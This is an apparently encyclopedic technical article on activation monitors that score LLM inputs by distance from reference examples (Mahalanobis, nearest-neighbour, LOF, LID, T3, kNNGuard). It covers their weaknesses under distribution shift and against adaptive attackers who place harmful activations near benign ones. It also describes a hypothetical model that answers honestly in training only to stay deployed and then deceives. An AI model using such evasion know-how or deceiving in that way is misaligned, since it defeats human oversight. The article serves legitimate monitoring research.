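# Activation monitors that compare a model with known examples: distribution shift and evasion

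## How these monitors compare activations with known examples

An activation monitor is a program that checks an AI system using its internal state. While a large language model (LLM, a neural network trained to continue text) processes a conversation, the monitor converts some of the numbers the network computes into a single score. If the score is high, the operator blocks the reply, sends the conversation to a human reviewer, or runs a slower and more careful check. Many activation monitors are classifiers, which engineers train on labelled examples of safe and unsafe conversations. Distance monitors instead measure how far a new case lies from a stored collection of known examples, usually harmless ones.

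Statisticians have long looked for outliers, and in the late 2010s image recognition researchers began applying outlier measures to the inner layers of neural networks. They wanted to catch pictures unlike anything in the training data and pictures altered to fool the network. With language models, the targets are mostly jailbreaks (prompts written to bypass a model's safety training), deceptive or otherwise harmful replies, and models that behave oddly under particular conditions. An advantage of this approach is that nobody has to foresee the harm, because the stored examples describe normal use and anything sufficiently unlike them gets a high score. How well this works depends on how the monitor measures difference and whether the stored examples still describe normal use.

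### From an activation to an alarm

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a fixed-length list of numbers for each token, called an activation. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) tested a monitor of this kind on two small open models. One of them, Qwen3.5-4B, has 32 layers and activations of 2,560 numbers. Each activation can be treated as a point in a space with 2,560 dimensions, where distance works as it does on a map, but with more coordinates. Training shapes this space so that inputs the network has to treat differently tend to end up in different regions. The distance between two activations therefore reflects content in a way that the distance between two strings of letters does not.

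A conversation of a thousand tokens yields a thousand activations at every layer, so the monitor's builder has to choose which to use. Monitors usually use the last token's activation. These models compute each token's activation from that token and the ones before it, so only the last activation draws on the whole text. *TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead scores every token of the reply as the model writes it. It uses eight layers, averages over a sliding window of eight tokens after dropping extreme values, smooths the result over time, and raises an alarm only when the score stays above the threshold for three tokens in a row. A language model then examines the prompt and the partial reply and decides whether to stop the reply.

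To build a reference set, engineers run known examples through the network and store the activations from the same layer and token position that the monitor will use later. Some methods need only a summary of those activations. Reference sets vary widely in size. Liu and colleagues used 8,000 benign and 10,000 malicious instructions. Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan (2026) used only 50 safe and 50 unsafe prompts for *kNNGuard*, the monitor that Ronchetti later audited. They report that building such a set takes under ten seconds.

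A score becomes an alarm only once somebody has set a threshold. The standard procedure is to score a batch of benign inputs, sort the scores and put the threshold at a high quantile. In symbols, if $S(x)$ is the score of input $x$, one picks $t_\alpha$ so that

$$\Pr_{x\ \text{benign}}\big(S(x) > t_\alpha\big) = \alpha .$$

The false-positive rate $\alpha$ is the share of benign inputs that the monitor flags. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) sets it at 1% on 2,160 benign conversations, so about 22 of them score above the threshold. The threshold is calculated without any harmful examples. The benign inputs used to calculate it must not be in the reference set, because a reference example is its own nearest neighbour at distance zero and would make the threshold far too low.

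Once the threshold is set, one can measure recall, the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags. Recall means little without the corresponding false-positive rate. Feng and colleagues trained a guard model, a classifier that learns from conversations labelled safe or unsafe, and tested it on kinds of misbehaviour absent from its training data. It caught 33.7% of cases at a false-positive rate of 0.5%, 38.8% at 1% and 44.1% at 2%.

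Many papers instead report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which needs no threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. If two harmful cases score 5 and 9 and two benign ones score 2 and 6, the harmful case scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A monitor can have a high AUROC and still miss every harmful case at a low false-positive rate. If 5% of benign inputs score above every harmful one and the other 95% score below, the AUROC is 0.95. Yet at a false-positive rate of 1% the monitor catches nothing, because the threshold falls within that top 5%, above every harmful input. For a service with a million benign conversations a day, even a 1% rate means ten thousand false alarms, so recall at a low false-positive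 rate is the figure that matters.

### The monitored model's own activations, or another model's

Papers on distance monitors often cover only briefly which network supplies the activations, though this choice affects the rest of the method. The monitor can use activations from the monitored model as that model reads the prompt and writes its reply, or it can feed the finished text to a separate model and score the separate model's activations.

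Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, used the monitored model's own activations, and their set-up shows why one might want to. They trained language models to answer questions properly when the prompt contained certain names ("Alice-like" names) and to apply a faulty rule of thumb when it contained others ("Bob-like" names). The reference set, which they call the trusted set, held easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The test used hard questions with names that were not in the reference set. The faulty rule and sound reasoning lead to the same answer on many questions, so one cannot tell from the answer which of the two the model used. The model's own activations may still differ between the two, whereas another network given only the text has just the names and the answer to go by.

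Feng and colleagues scored the activations of their guard model and, for comparison, those of the pretrained network from which they had made it, before any safety training. The guard model alone had an average recall of 38.8%. Adding a distance score based on its last-token activations raised recall to 44.8%, while the same score based on the pretrained network's last-token activations raised it only to 39.4%. The labelled training had apparently arranged the activations in a way that made distances useful. So although the distance score needs no harmful examples of its own, it still depended a good deal on a network trained on many of them. Both networks were reading finished conversations, so the comparison doesn't show how well the score would work on a monitored model's own activations.

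Feng and colleagues did not let the distance score replace the guard model. They added the two together,

$$S_{\text{combined}}(x) = S_{\text{guard}}(x) + \lambda\, S_{\text{distance}}(x),$$

with the weight $\lambda$ as large as it could be without lowering recall on familiar kinds of unsafe conversation. Some such weight is necessary because the scales have nothing to do with each other: their distances typically ran from 50 to 100, while the guard model's outputs were much smaller.

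The kNNGuard monitor uses an ordinary LLM, but prefixes the user's prompt with an instruction to classify it as on-topic or off-topic. Even if the same LLM will answer the user, its activations while classifying the prompt may differ from those while answering. kNNGuard also runs a second comparison on the output of a small sentence encoder, a separate network that turns a text into a single vector, and gives more weight to whichever of the two scores is further from the midpoint.

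A separate network does not change when developers retrain the monitored model, and it works when that model's internals are inaccessible. However, it requires extra computation and can detect only what appears in the text.

### Mahalanobis distance

Mahalanobis distance, which the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis introduced in 1936, measures how unusual an activation is by its distance from the average of the reference set, in units of the usual spread in that direction. Ordinary (Euclidean) distance is the simplest measure, but it ignores the fact that activations vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others.

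The computation starts with the mean of the $n$ reference activations $h_1, \dots, h_n$ and their covariance matrix, which records how much the set varies along each direction and how the coordinates move together:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (h_i-\mu)(h_i-\mu)^{\top}.$$

A new activation $h$ then has the distance

$$D(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu)} .$$

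A two-dimensional reference set might have its mean at the origin, a variance of 100 along the first axis, a variance of 1 along the second, and no correlation between them. The point (10, 0) lies 10 units from the mean and the point (0, 3) lies 3 units from it, so (10, 0) is more unusual by Euclidean distance. But its Mahalanobis distance is $\sqrt{10^2/100} = 1$, while that of (0, 3) is $\sqrt{3^2/1} = 3$. The order reverses because (10, 0) is only one standard deviation from the mean along its axis, while (0, 3) is three standard deviations away along its own.

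If we fit a Gaussian (a bell curve in many dimensions) to the reference set, the logarithm of its probability density at $h$ equals $-\tfrac{1}{2}D(h)^2$ plus a constant. Ranking inputs by Mahalanobis distance is therefore the same as ranking them by how improbable they are under that Gaussian. The Gaussian describes the reference activations well if they form one elongated cloud. If they form several separate clumps, the mean may fall in an empty region between them, and an activation there gets a low score even though nothing in the reference set resembles it.

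The formula needs the inverse of the covariance matrix, which is hard to estimate when activations have many dimensions. For activations of 2,560 numbers, the matrix has about 3.3 million distinct entries. A set of $n$ examples varies along at most $n-1$ directions, so with fewer examples than dimensions the matrix has no inverse. A bank of 100 prompts like kNNGuard's would leave more than 2,400 directions with an estimated variance of zero. With somewhat more examples than dimensions, the inverse exists but is unreliable. If the estimated variance in some direction is 0.0001, mostly because the sample was small, a deviation of 0.1 counts as ten standard deviations and the monitor raises an alarm because of sampling error.

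The usual remedy is shrinkage. Liu and colleagues replace $\Sigma$ by $\Sigma + \lambda I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, which adds the same amount $\lambda$ to the variance in every direction. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the deviation of 0.1 in the example counts as about one standard deviation instead of ten, while directions with a large variance hardly change. If $\lambda$ is much larger than the estimated variances, the ranking becomes close to that of Euclidean distance. Johnston and colleagues, who also had few examples for the number of dimensions, discarded the directions without any variance for one of their detectors. This avoids the numerical problem, but the detector then ignores any movement in directions where trusted examples never move, which are arguably the most important ones to monitor.

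Mahalanobis scoring came to neural networks through image recognition. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) computed a separate mean for each class of image, used one covariance matrix for all classes, and scored each picture by its squared distance from the nearest class mean. They combined the scores from several layers, using weights fitted on validation examples. On a network trained on the CIFAR-100 image collection, with the threshold set to accept 95% of CIFAR-100 pictures, the method flagged 90.9% of pictures from an unrelated collection, compared with 45.6% for the best earlier method. Language-model monitors usually have no such classes, so they fit one Gaussian to all the benign examples.

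A variant uses two reference sets, one benign and one harmful, and scores the difference:

$$r(h) = D_{\text{benign}}(h)^2 - D_{\text{harmful}}(h)^2 .$$

Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*, argue for this contrastive form because they find that a monitor with only benign examples tends to confuse unfamiliar harmless inputs with malicious ones. For example, a harmless prompt on an unfamiliar subject might have squared distances of 90 from the benign set and 88 from the harmful set, while a plainly malicious prompt might have squared distances of 60 and 20. Distance from the benign set alone ranks the harmless prompt as more suspicious (90 against 60). The contrastive score, which subtracts the second distance from the first, ranks the malicious prompt as more suspicious (40 against 2).

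This repair gives up part of what made distance monitors attractive. Someone now has to supply harmful examples, and a new kind of harm that lies far from both sets gets a middling score, just as the harmless novelty does. In one special case the method even ceases to be distinctive. If both sets share a single covariance matrix, the squared terms in $h$ cancel and what remains is

$$r(h) = 2\,h^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{benign}}) + \text{constant},$$

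which is an ordinary linear classifier. Liu and colleagues estimate a covariance for each set, so their score keeps its curvature, but it is still closer in spirit to a classifier than to a test for novelty.

### Distance to the nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour monitor stores all the reference activations and computes the distance from the new activation to each. The kNN score is the $k$-th smallest distance, or the average of the $k$ smallest. A high score means that few stored examples lie nearby. This method doesn't require the reference activations to form any particular shape.

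Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, made the case for this method on image networks. They first divide each activation by its length, so that every point lies on a sphere of radius 1, and then take the Euclidean distance to the $k$-th neighbour:

$$z = \frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}, \qquad r_k(z) = \lVert z - z_{(k)}\rVert .$$

The distances did poorly on raw activations and much better on normalised ones. But normalisation discards magnitude, so the activations (1, 0) and (10, 0) become the same point. The threshold was set so that 95% of known data passed. Image researchers call this a true positive rate of 95% because they count familiar inputs as the positives. In safety monitoring, the same setting is a false-positive rate of 5%.

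Other monitors use cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For vectors of length 1 the choice makes no difference to the ranking of neighbours, since

$$\lVert a-b\rVert^2 = 2\,(1-\cos\theta),$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $a$ and $b$. What does make a difference is the point from which one measures the angle. kNNGuard first subtracts the mean of its bank from each coordinate and divides by the standard deviation, so its angles have their vertex at the centre of the bank. An input whose activations sit far from that centre for some reason unrelated to safety will look different from all the stored examples at once.

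Choosing $k$ involves a trade-off. With $k = 1$, a single stray example in the reference set, such as an attack mislabelled as benign, gives every similar attack a low score. With $k = 50$, it would take fifty such examples. But a large $k$ also gives high scores to rare kinds of harmless input, because the set contains only a few similar examples. Sun and colleagues chose $k = 50$ for an image dataset with ten classes and $k = 200$ for one with a hundred.

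kNNGuard uses neighbours in another way. Its bank contains safe examples (label 0) and unsafe ones (label 1), and in each of nine layers the monitor takes the thirteen nearest and averages their labels with weights inversely proportional to distance:

$$s(h) = \frac{\sum_i y_i / d_i}{\sum_i 1/d_i}.$$

With three neighbours, an unsafe one at distance 0.1 and two safe ones at distance 0.2, the weights are 10, 5 and 5 and the score is 0.5. Layers in which the safe and unsafe examples lie further apart, relative to the scatter within each group, get more weight in the final average. An input far from everything in the bank still has thirteen nearest neighbours, and its score is the mix of their labels, so the monitor measures resemblance to known harm more than how unusual the input is.

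Sun and colleagues ran a statistical test on their activations and found that the Gaussian assumption failed. They then compared the Gaussian approach, Mahalanobis distance, with nearest neighbours on a standard image network. When each method accepted 95% of familiar pictures, nearest neighbours also accepted 29% of unfamiliar ones and Mahalanobis distance accepted 38%, on average over five collections. Mahalanobis distance did better on three of the five, and on one of these it accepted 9% against 28%. It did much worse on the other two, accepting 68% against 19% and 84% against 48%, so nearest neighbours, whose results varied less, had the better average.

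Mahalanobis and kNN monitors differ less in storage and speed than one might expect. Mahalanobis distance needs only a mean and a matrix, however many examples were used to compute them, while a kNN monitor has to keep the whole reference set. But search software can find approximate neighbours among billions of stored vectors within milliseconds.

### Local outlier factor

A kNN score treats a given distance the same way everywhere, which causes errors when some parts of the reference set are crowded and others sparse. Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues illustrated this in *LOF* (2000) with a drawing of 502 points. Four hundred form a loose cluster, a hundred form a tight one, and one of the remaining two lies just outside the tight cluster. That point is visibly an outlier, but its distance to the tight cluster is smaller than the usual gap between neighbours in the loose one, so any cut-off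 that flags it also flags the loose cluster. A set of ordinary conversations could easily look like this, with thousands of near-identical customer-service requests close together and open-ended chat spread thinly over the rest.

The local outlier factor compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours. Write $k\text{-dist}(o)$ for the distance from a stored point $o$ to its own $k$-th neighbour, and $N_k(h)$ for the $k$ nearest neighbours of the new activation $h$. The reachability distance

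$$\text{reach}_k(h,o) = \max\{\,k\text{-dist}(o),\ d(h,o)\,\}$$

is the actual distance when the two points are far apart. For points very close to $o$ it is a fixed minimum, which damps random fluctuations. The local density around $h$ is the inverse of the average reachability distance to its neighbours, and the factor itself is the neighbours' average density divided by that of $h$:

$$\text{lrd}(h) = \left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in N_k(h)} \text{reach}_k(h,o)\right)^{-1}, \qquad \text{LOF}(h) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in N_k(h)} \frac{\text{lrd}(o)}{\text{lrd}(h)} .$$

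If the neighbours of $h$ have an average reachability distance of 0.5, their density is 2. If $h$ has an average of 2, its density is 0.5 and its factor is 2/0.5 = 4. Breunig and colleagues proved that the factor stays close to 1 for points deep inside a cluster, whether the cluster is tight or loose, as long as its spacing is fairly even. They also assume that the data contain no duplicates, since enough exact copies of a point make the density infinite. Real chat logs repeat the same greetings many times, so anyone who builds a reference set from them has to remove the copies first.

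Johnston and colleagues computed both this factor and Mahalanobis distance on the activations of their quirky models, and found a correlation of 0.97 between the two detectors' scores. The choice of formula therefore made little difference for those activations, whereas Sun and colleagues found large gaps on images. The most likely explanation is that the effect of the formula depends on the shape of the reference set. Johnston and colleagues drew each reference set from one narrow task, so its activations would form a single compact cluster, for which the two methods should give similar scores.

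### Local intrinsic dimensionality

The remaining method measures something other than remoteness. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) estimates how many dimensions the data fill around a point, and the underlying idea is volume. Double the radius of a disc and its area grows fourfold; double the radius of a ball and its volume grows eightfold. Someone who knew only the radii $r_1, r_2$ and the volumes $V_1, V_2$ could recover the dimension as

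$$m = \frac{\ln(V_2/V_1)}{\ln(r_2/r_1)},$$

which gives $\ln 4/\ln 2 = 2$ for the disc and $\ln 8/\ln 2 = 3$ for the ball. With data one cannot measure volume, so one counts how quickly neighbours accumulate as the radius grows. The data around a point may fill far fewer dimensions than the space has coordinates, in the way that a sheet of paper in a room is a two-dimensional thing in three-dimensional space.

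Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, brought the measure to the inner layers of neural networks. They estimate it from the distances $r_1 \le \dots \le r_k$ to the $k$ nearest neighbours:

$$\widehat{\text{LID}}(h) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}.$$

Suppose a point has four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 4 and 8. Dividing by the largest gives 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1, whose logarithms are −2.08, −1.39, −0.69 and 0. Their average is −1.04, and the estimate is the negative reciprocal of that, about 0.96, because the number of neighbours grows with distance roughly as it would along a line. If the distances are instead 7, 7.5, 7.8 and 8, the average is about −0.056 and the estimate is about 17.9. All four neighbours now lie between distances 7 and 8, as happens in spaces of many dimensions, where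 most of a ball's volume is near its surface.

In both cases the fourth neighbour is at distance 8, so a kNN score with $k = 4$ would treat the two points as equally unusual. Ma and colleagues illustrate this with a drawing of two points that each have 50 neighbours at the same average distance. Density measures cannot distinguish them, but their LID estimates are 1.53 and 4.36. Conversely, LID does not measure how far a point is from the reference set, because its formula uses only the ratios of the neighbour distances. A point with neighbours at 70, 75, 78 and 80 therefore also gets 17.9.

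Ma and colleagues argue that an attack raises local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) because natural inputs lie on low-dimensional surfaces within the activation space. An attacker can push an input in any direction, and most directions lead off the surface. The altered point then has neighbours on several surfaces, which together span more dimensions than any one of them. Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues (2021) later supported this argument in *Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Signals Adversarial Perturbations* by proving a lower bound on the LID of an altered point that rises with the size of the alteration. The theory therefore gives little assurance that LID will reveal small alterations. The same is true of a jailbreak in fluent prose, because it is not a slightly altered harmless input.

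The estimate depends on the number of neighbours. With too few, such as four, it can be calculated but is unstable, and with too many it no longer describes the area around the point. Ma and colleagues found that 20 neighbours from a random batch of 100 examples could suffice. They computed the estimate at every layer and, instead of setting a threshold on it, trained a classifier on the results from normal inputs, inputs with random noise, and attacks. Their detector therefore needed labelled attacks. It outperformed several earlier detectors on five attack methods, but failed against attackers who designed their inputs to evade it.

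### Changed use, crafted inputs, a changed model

Each of these scores compares a new activation with stored ones, and the threshold is set from a sample of benign scores. The comparison stays reliable as long as new benign inputs resemble the stored examples, nobody chooses inputs to get a low score, and the network that produces the activations doesn't change. Each of these conditions can fail independently.

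Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs or model in use and those from which the reference set came. An input unlike the reference data is called out-of-distribution (OOD). Feng and colleagues simulate a change in ordinary use by translating harmless conversations into Swahili, a language absent from their reference set. Ronchetti changes prompt length instead, scoring prompts of more than 1,000 tokens against a reference bank in which no prompt exceeds 256. A monitor with a false alarm rate of 1% on last month's benign inputs may not keep that rate this month, and the likely result is many more false alarms. Ronchetti's test also shows a less obvious problem. When a shift affects both safe and unsafe inputs, the monitor can become worse at ranking them relative to each other, and changing the threshold won't fix that.

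Attackers can also craft inputs to make the model misbehave. An oblivious attacker does this without considering the monitor, so a distance monitor may detect any unusual activations that result. An adaptive attacker knows about the monitor and tries to evade it by finding a harmful input whose activations lie close to the benign examples. Recall can then collapse while the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic stays unchanged, and an operator who looks only at the number of alarms won't notice the drop.

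Finally, developers often retrain their models, after which the stored activations describe an earlier version. They can fix this by recomputing the reference set. The problem is harder to fix if training has, deliberately or accidentally, brought the activations of harmful behaviour closer to those of harmless behaviour, or if someone tampered with the model before the engineers collected the reference set. In the second case, the reference activations come from the tampered model, and nobody may have a clean copy for comparison. Retraining the monitored model does not directly affect a monitor that uses a separate network, because that network's activations on any given text stay the same, but the monitored model may begin to write different texts.

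## The case for modelling what is normal

Engineers can train a classifier only on harms that somebody has thought of and collected. If a new kind of harm resembles nothing in the training data, the classifier may pass it with a confident score. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a cat-and-mouse game in which an attacker needs only one kind of prompt that the training missed, while the defender has to keep extending the list. Failures can also surprise developers when nobody is attacking. Feng and colleagues, who built a benchmark of failures unlike a monitor's training data, attribute many safety failures to unusual prompts or replies that developers did not foresee.

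Harmless examples are plentiful by comparison. Any service in use produces them every day, and public collections contain tens of thousands of ordinary requests. Ganguly and colleagues also claim that ordinary requests, though varied, fill a fairly small region of a network's representation space, and that an attack has to leave that region to get past a model's safety training. If so, a monitor that models this region accurately should catch attacks that nobody has seen before. The approach depends heavily on this claim, because no amount of harmless data would help a monitor detect a harmful request that is represented like a harmless one.

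### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Some failures cannot be seen in a model's output. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with the researcher Mark Xu, asked whether one can detect an AI system's bad behaviour without knowing exactly what it looks like. Xu had worked on this with Paul Christiano at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), and Christiano described their approach in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of finding out what a model knows but does not report.

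In Christiano's example, a model predicts what security cameras will show over the next hour in a vault that holds a diamond. In a set of trusted cases, the diamond appears on camera because it is still there. In a new case, the model again predicts that the diamond will appear, but the reason might be that a thief will leave a fake in its place or tamper with the cameras. The prediction is the same either way, so checking it can't distinguish these cases. Christiano proposes to explain how the model's computation produces the prediction in the trusted cases, then test whether that explanation also covers the new one. If it doesn't, the detector flags the case.

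More formally, let $f(x)$ be a number that measures some property of the model's output on input $x$, such as whether the diamond appears safe, and let $D$ be the trusted set. For a new input $x^*$, the detector has to work out how much of the deviation

$$f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}_{x\in D}[f(x)]$$

comes from the mechanisms that make $f$ vary on $D$, and how much comes from something new.

The detector should flag a model that handles an ordinary input in a new way, but not one that handles a strange input in its usual way. Christiano's main worry of this kind is a model that predicts honestly during training only because it expects that to keep it in use, and starts giving deliberately false answers after deployment. Much of the same network is active before and after the change, but the answers are produced for a different reason. Researchers could test a smaller case today, using stories in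 which a character gets a fact wrong. The model may have written the wrong answer because it does not know the right one, or because it thinks the character doesn't. A detector that has seen only examples of the first should flag the second.

A distance monitor is a rough substitute for such a detector. It records where an activation lies but not what caused it. It will miss the difference between two mechanisms that produce similar activations at the chosen layer, and it will raise false alarms if one mechanism produces very different activations for different subjects. Christiano wanted an explanation of the computation itself, but he admitted that ARC did not yet have an adequate definition of "explanation" and thought there was a good chance that finding an explanation for a real model would be impossible. He also welcomed practical methods that work on large networks without a full theory.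 Johnston and colleagues tried some of these methods on their "quirky" models, reasoning that developers could respond to an alarm by discarding the output or investigating it more closely.

Christiano acknowledged that the detector can raise false alarms. One kind occurs even when use has not changed. Suppose developers believe that bad mechanisms, such as tampering, account for at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the trusted cases. The detector then flags new cases due to any mechanism that it could leave out while still explaining a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the trusted cases. If three mechanisms account for 90%, 8% and 2% of those cases and $\varepsilon = 5\%$, it can leave out the third, because the other two explain 98%, but not the second, because the others explain only 92%. It therefore flags every new case due to the third mechanism, which may be harmless. Christiano considers this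 problem mild, because a cleaner trusted set allows a smaller $\varepsilon$.

He worries more about benign novelty. If the trusted cases include no attempted thefts, and the AI then stops a thief with a clever defence, the diamond is safe for a reason absent from those cases. The detector may flag the defence as readily as it would flag tampering. Vaniver, a commenter on the Alignment Forum version of the post, replied that the typical important case looks more like this one. That seems right for any system that people want to use for new things.

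Christiano sketches a fix that adds a second sensor, a pressure plate under the diamond. Whether no thief comes or a defence stops one, the camera and the plate agree for the same underlying reason, that the diamond is safe. If someone tampers with the sensors, no such fact explains both readings. A detector that checked for this common cause could accept a clever defence and reject tampering. ARC had mostly set this idea aside until it knew how its explanations would work. A distance monitor has no equivalent fix, because an activation's distance from the reference set does not depend on why the activation is unfamiliar.

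The post contains no experiments but proposes a demanding one. A defender commits to a detection method, and an attacker then decides how to plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger) in the model. The defender then only has to recognise inputs that contain the trigger. Christiano writes that if the defender won reliably, it would be a meaningful sign that one can tell mechanisms apart.

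### Trust The Typical

Ganguly and colleagues presented their monitor, T3, at ICLR 2026. It measures distances between text embeddings from three separate sentence encoders. Because it doesn't use the activations of the model that answers the user, it would miss the case that concerned Christiano, in which an ordinary-looking output has a new cause.

If 1,024 coordinates vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1, nearly every point lies about 32 units (the square root of 1,024) from the mean, give or take 0.7. Normal points therefore form a thin shell, and a point near the mean is as unusual as one far outside the shell. Ganguly and colleagues found that the embeddings of 10,000 ordinary prompts follow this pattern closely. A Mahalanobis score captures only part of this pattern, because it treats any point near the mean as safe.

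T3 instead draws a ball around each reference embedding that reaches to its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the reference set. It records whether the new prompt falls inside any of these balls, and how many. It also draws a ball around the new prompt that reaches to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the other prompts in the same test batch, and records whether any reference embeddings fall inside, and what share of them do. Computing these four features with each of three encoders gives twelve numbers per prompt. A standard density model, either a mixture of Gaussians or a one-class support vector machine (which draws a boundary around normal examples), learns what these numbers look like for safe prompts and scores new prompts.

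In the main tests, the reference set held 40,000 prompts from public collections of instructions and chats. Ganguly and colleagues compared T3 with guard models, two commercial moderation services and older distance methods. Their main error measure is FPR@95, which they define as the share of safe prompts flagged at a threshold that catches 95% of harmful ones. The published values fit a different definition better. A test with 250 safe and 46 harmful prompts gave 4.35%, which is 2 in 46, and another with 1,500 safe and 600 harmful prompts gave 22.17%, which is 133 in 600. No whole number of safe prompts gives either percentage. The figures apparently follow the convention of image research and give the share of harmful prompts that the monitor misses when it flags 5% of safe ones, so lower is still better.

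| Harmful prompts from | T3 AUROC | T3 FPR@95 | Lowest FPR@95 of any other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 0.994 | 2.0% | 51.7% (Perspective API) |
| Davidson | 0.991 | 3.5% | 10.7% (Perspective API) |
| Civil Comments | 0.968 | 17.2% | 14.1% (Perspective API) |
| AdvBench | 0.958 | 17.3% | 66.5% (PolyGuard) |
| HarmBench | 0.810 | 58.5% | 36.0% (Llama Guard 3) |
| BeaverTails | 0.608 | 87.6% | 72.7% (PolyGuard) |

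These results are for the one-class version. Perspective API is a commercial toxicity filter, and PolyGuard and Llama Guard are guard models. Ganguly and colleagues claim improvements of up to 40 times over specialised safety models. For OffensEval, they get a 37-fold improvement by comparing T3 with a guard model that scored 75.2%, although Perspective API did better. Several guard models in the study score 100% on this measure because they give only a yes-or-no verdict, which leaves no threshold to adjust.

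The first three benchmarks contain insults and hate speech from social media and comment sections, while the safe test prompts came from the same kinds of collection as the reference set. A monitor could therefore do well by distinguishing comments from instructions, and the tests included no harmless comments to reveal this. AdvBench, HarmBench and BeaverTails are closer in form to the reference set, and T3 missed more than half of the harmful prompts on two of them. Simpler scores did worse. On AdvBench, a kNN score on text embeddings had an AUROC of 0.42 and Mahalanobis distance had 0.27, so the harmful prompts tended to be closer to the reference data than the safe ones.

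Much of T3's advantage comes from the features that depend on the test batch. Without them, FPR@95 on four benchmarks was between 21% and 35%, compared with 0.1% to 1.6% for the full method. These features work well when a batch contains many similar harmful prompts, because such prompts are one another's nearest neighbours and their balls are too small to reach any reference data. A single harmful prompt among benign ones is another matter. Suppose the other $n-1$ prompts in the batch come from the same distribution as the reference set, and rank them together with one reference example by distance from the harmful prompt. All $n$ of these points come from the same distribution, so the reference example is equally likely to take any rank, and

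$$\Pr(\text{the reference example is among the } k \text{ nearest}) = \frac{k}{n}.$$

Ganguly and colleagues prove that the same value holds for a benign prompt. The argument works wherever the harmful prompt lies, so the batch features contain no information about a lone attack. If the benchmark tests scored harmful prompts together, as the formulas suggest, the results overstate performance for a service where attacks are rare.

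FPR@95 on OffensEval also depended on the encoder, rising from 2% in the main results to 41% with a larger encoder of 4 billion parameters. The evidence on speed is better. Ganguly and colleagues built T3 into vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, and checked replies about every 20 words as a small model wrote them. This added 1.5% to the running time for 500 prompts and 6% for 5,000.

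Several of the tests changed the subject or language, but only for the harmful prompts. With a reference set of general prompts, T3 had an AUROC above 0.995 on policy violations about code and human resources, and between 0.977 and 0.982 on toxic prompts in each of 14 languages. Harmful Japanese prompts therefore score high, but without harmless Japanese prompts for comparison, nobody can tell whether those would score high too. In another test, on the WildGuardMix collection, Ganguly and colleagues counted every prompt with an adversarial style as harmful, even if its content was harmless, so false alarms on these harmless prompts counted as successes.

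The T3 paper also tested harmless prompts that sound alarming, using OR-Bench, a benchmark for excessive refusals. T3's best FPR@95 was 22.2%, against 14.8% for Llama Guard. But this test used a new reference set built from 3,500 of OR-Bench's own safe prompts. The result is useful to an operator who already has examples of the new benign use, but is little help in estimating the false alarms before those examples have been collected.

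Ganguly and colleagues concede that T3 and all the other methods did about as well as chance on hh-rlhf, a dataset of paired chatbot replies in which people had preferred one reply of each pair. The methods used the preferred replies as the reference set, and the rejected ones counted as harmful. Ganguly and colleagues blame the "safe" replies, which contain a good deal of profanity, and conclude that the method needs a carefully curated reference set. Their appendix lists the same dataset as a source for the main reference set. The need for curation weakens the argument from plentiful data, because real logs also contain harmful requests that somebody has to remove. For cases near the boundary between safe and harmful, they recommend a second monitor that reasons about the user's intent.

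No test included an adaptive attacker. The closest test used 46 jailbreaks designed to look like innocent educational questions, on which T3 had an encouraging AUROC of 0.98. But other researchers had written these prompts to get past language models' safety training, without knowing about T3.

### kNNGuard

The case for kNNGuard is that it lets an operator respond quickly to a new harm. Its bank contains both safe and unsafe examples, so it doesn't model only what is normal. When a new kind of attack appears, or an assistant gets a new job, the operator adds labelled examples without changing the language model. Using 13,854 prompts, Abdelfattah and colleagues, from the security company Mindgard and Lancaster University, built the bank in 6.9 minutes, while fine-tuning the same model took almost seven hours.

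kNNGuard measures distance in two spaces, the activations of an unmodified language model that is classifying the prompt and the embeddings of a sentence encoder, so neither score uses the activations of a model answering the user. Ronchetti's audit shows why the choice of space matters. In one of its tests the monitor had to recognise answers that a given passage did not support. On short texts, the sentence embeddings did no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.52, while the activations reached 0.995 on one model and 0.992 on the other, Ronchetti found. The scoring rule and the labelled examples were the same. An encoder records roughly what a text is about, and a supported answer and an unsupported one are about the same thing. A language model that has received an instruction to judge the answer computes something closer to a verdict, which its activations then reflect. This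 is good evidence for using activations, though less so for the idea that harm is unusual, since the bank contained examples of both answers.

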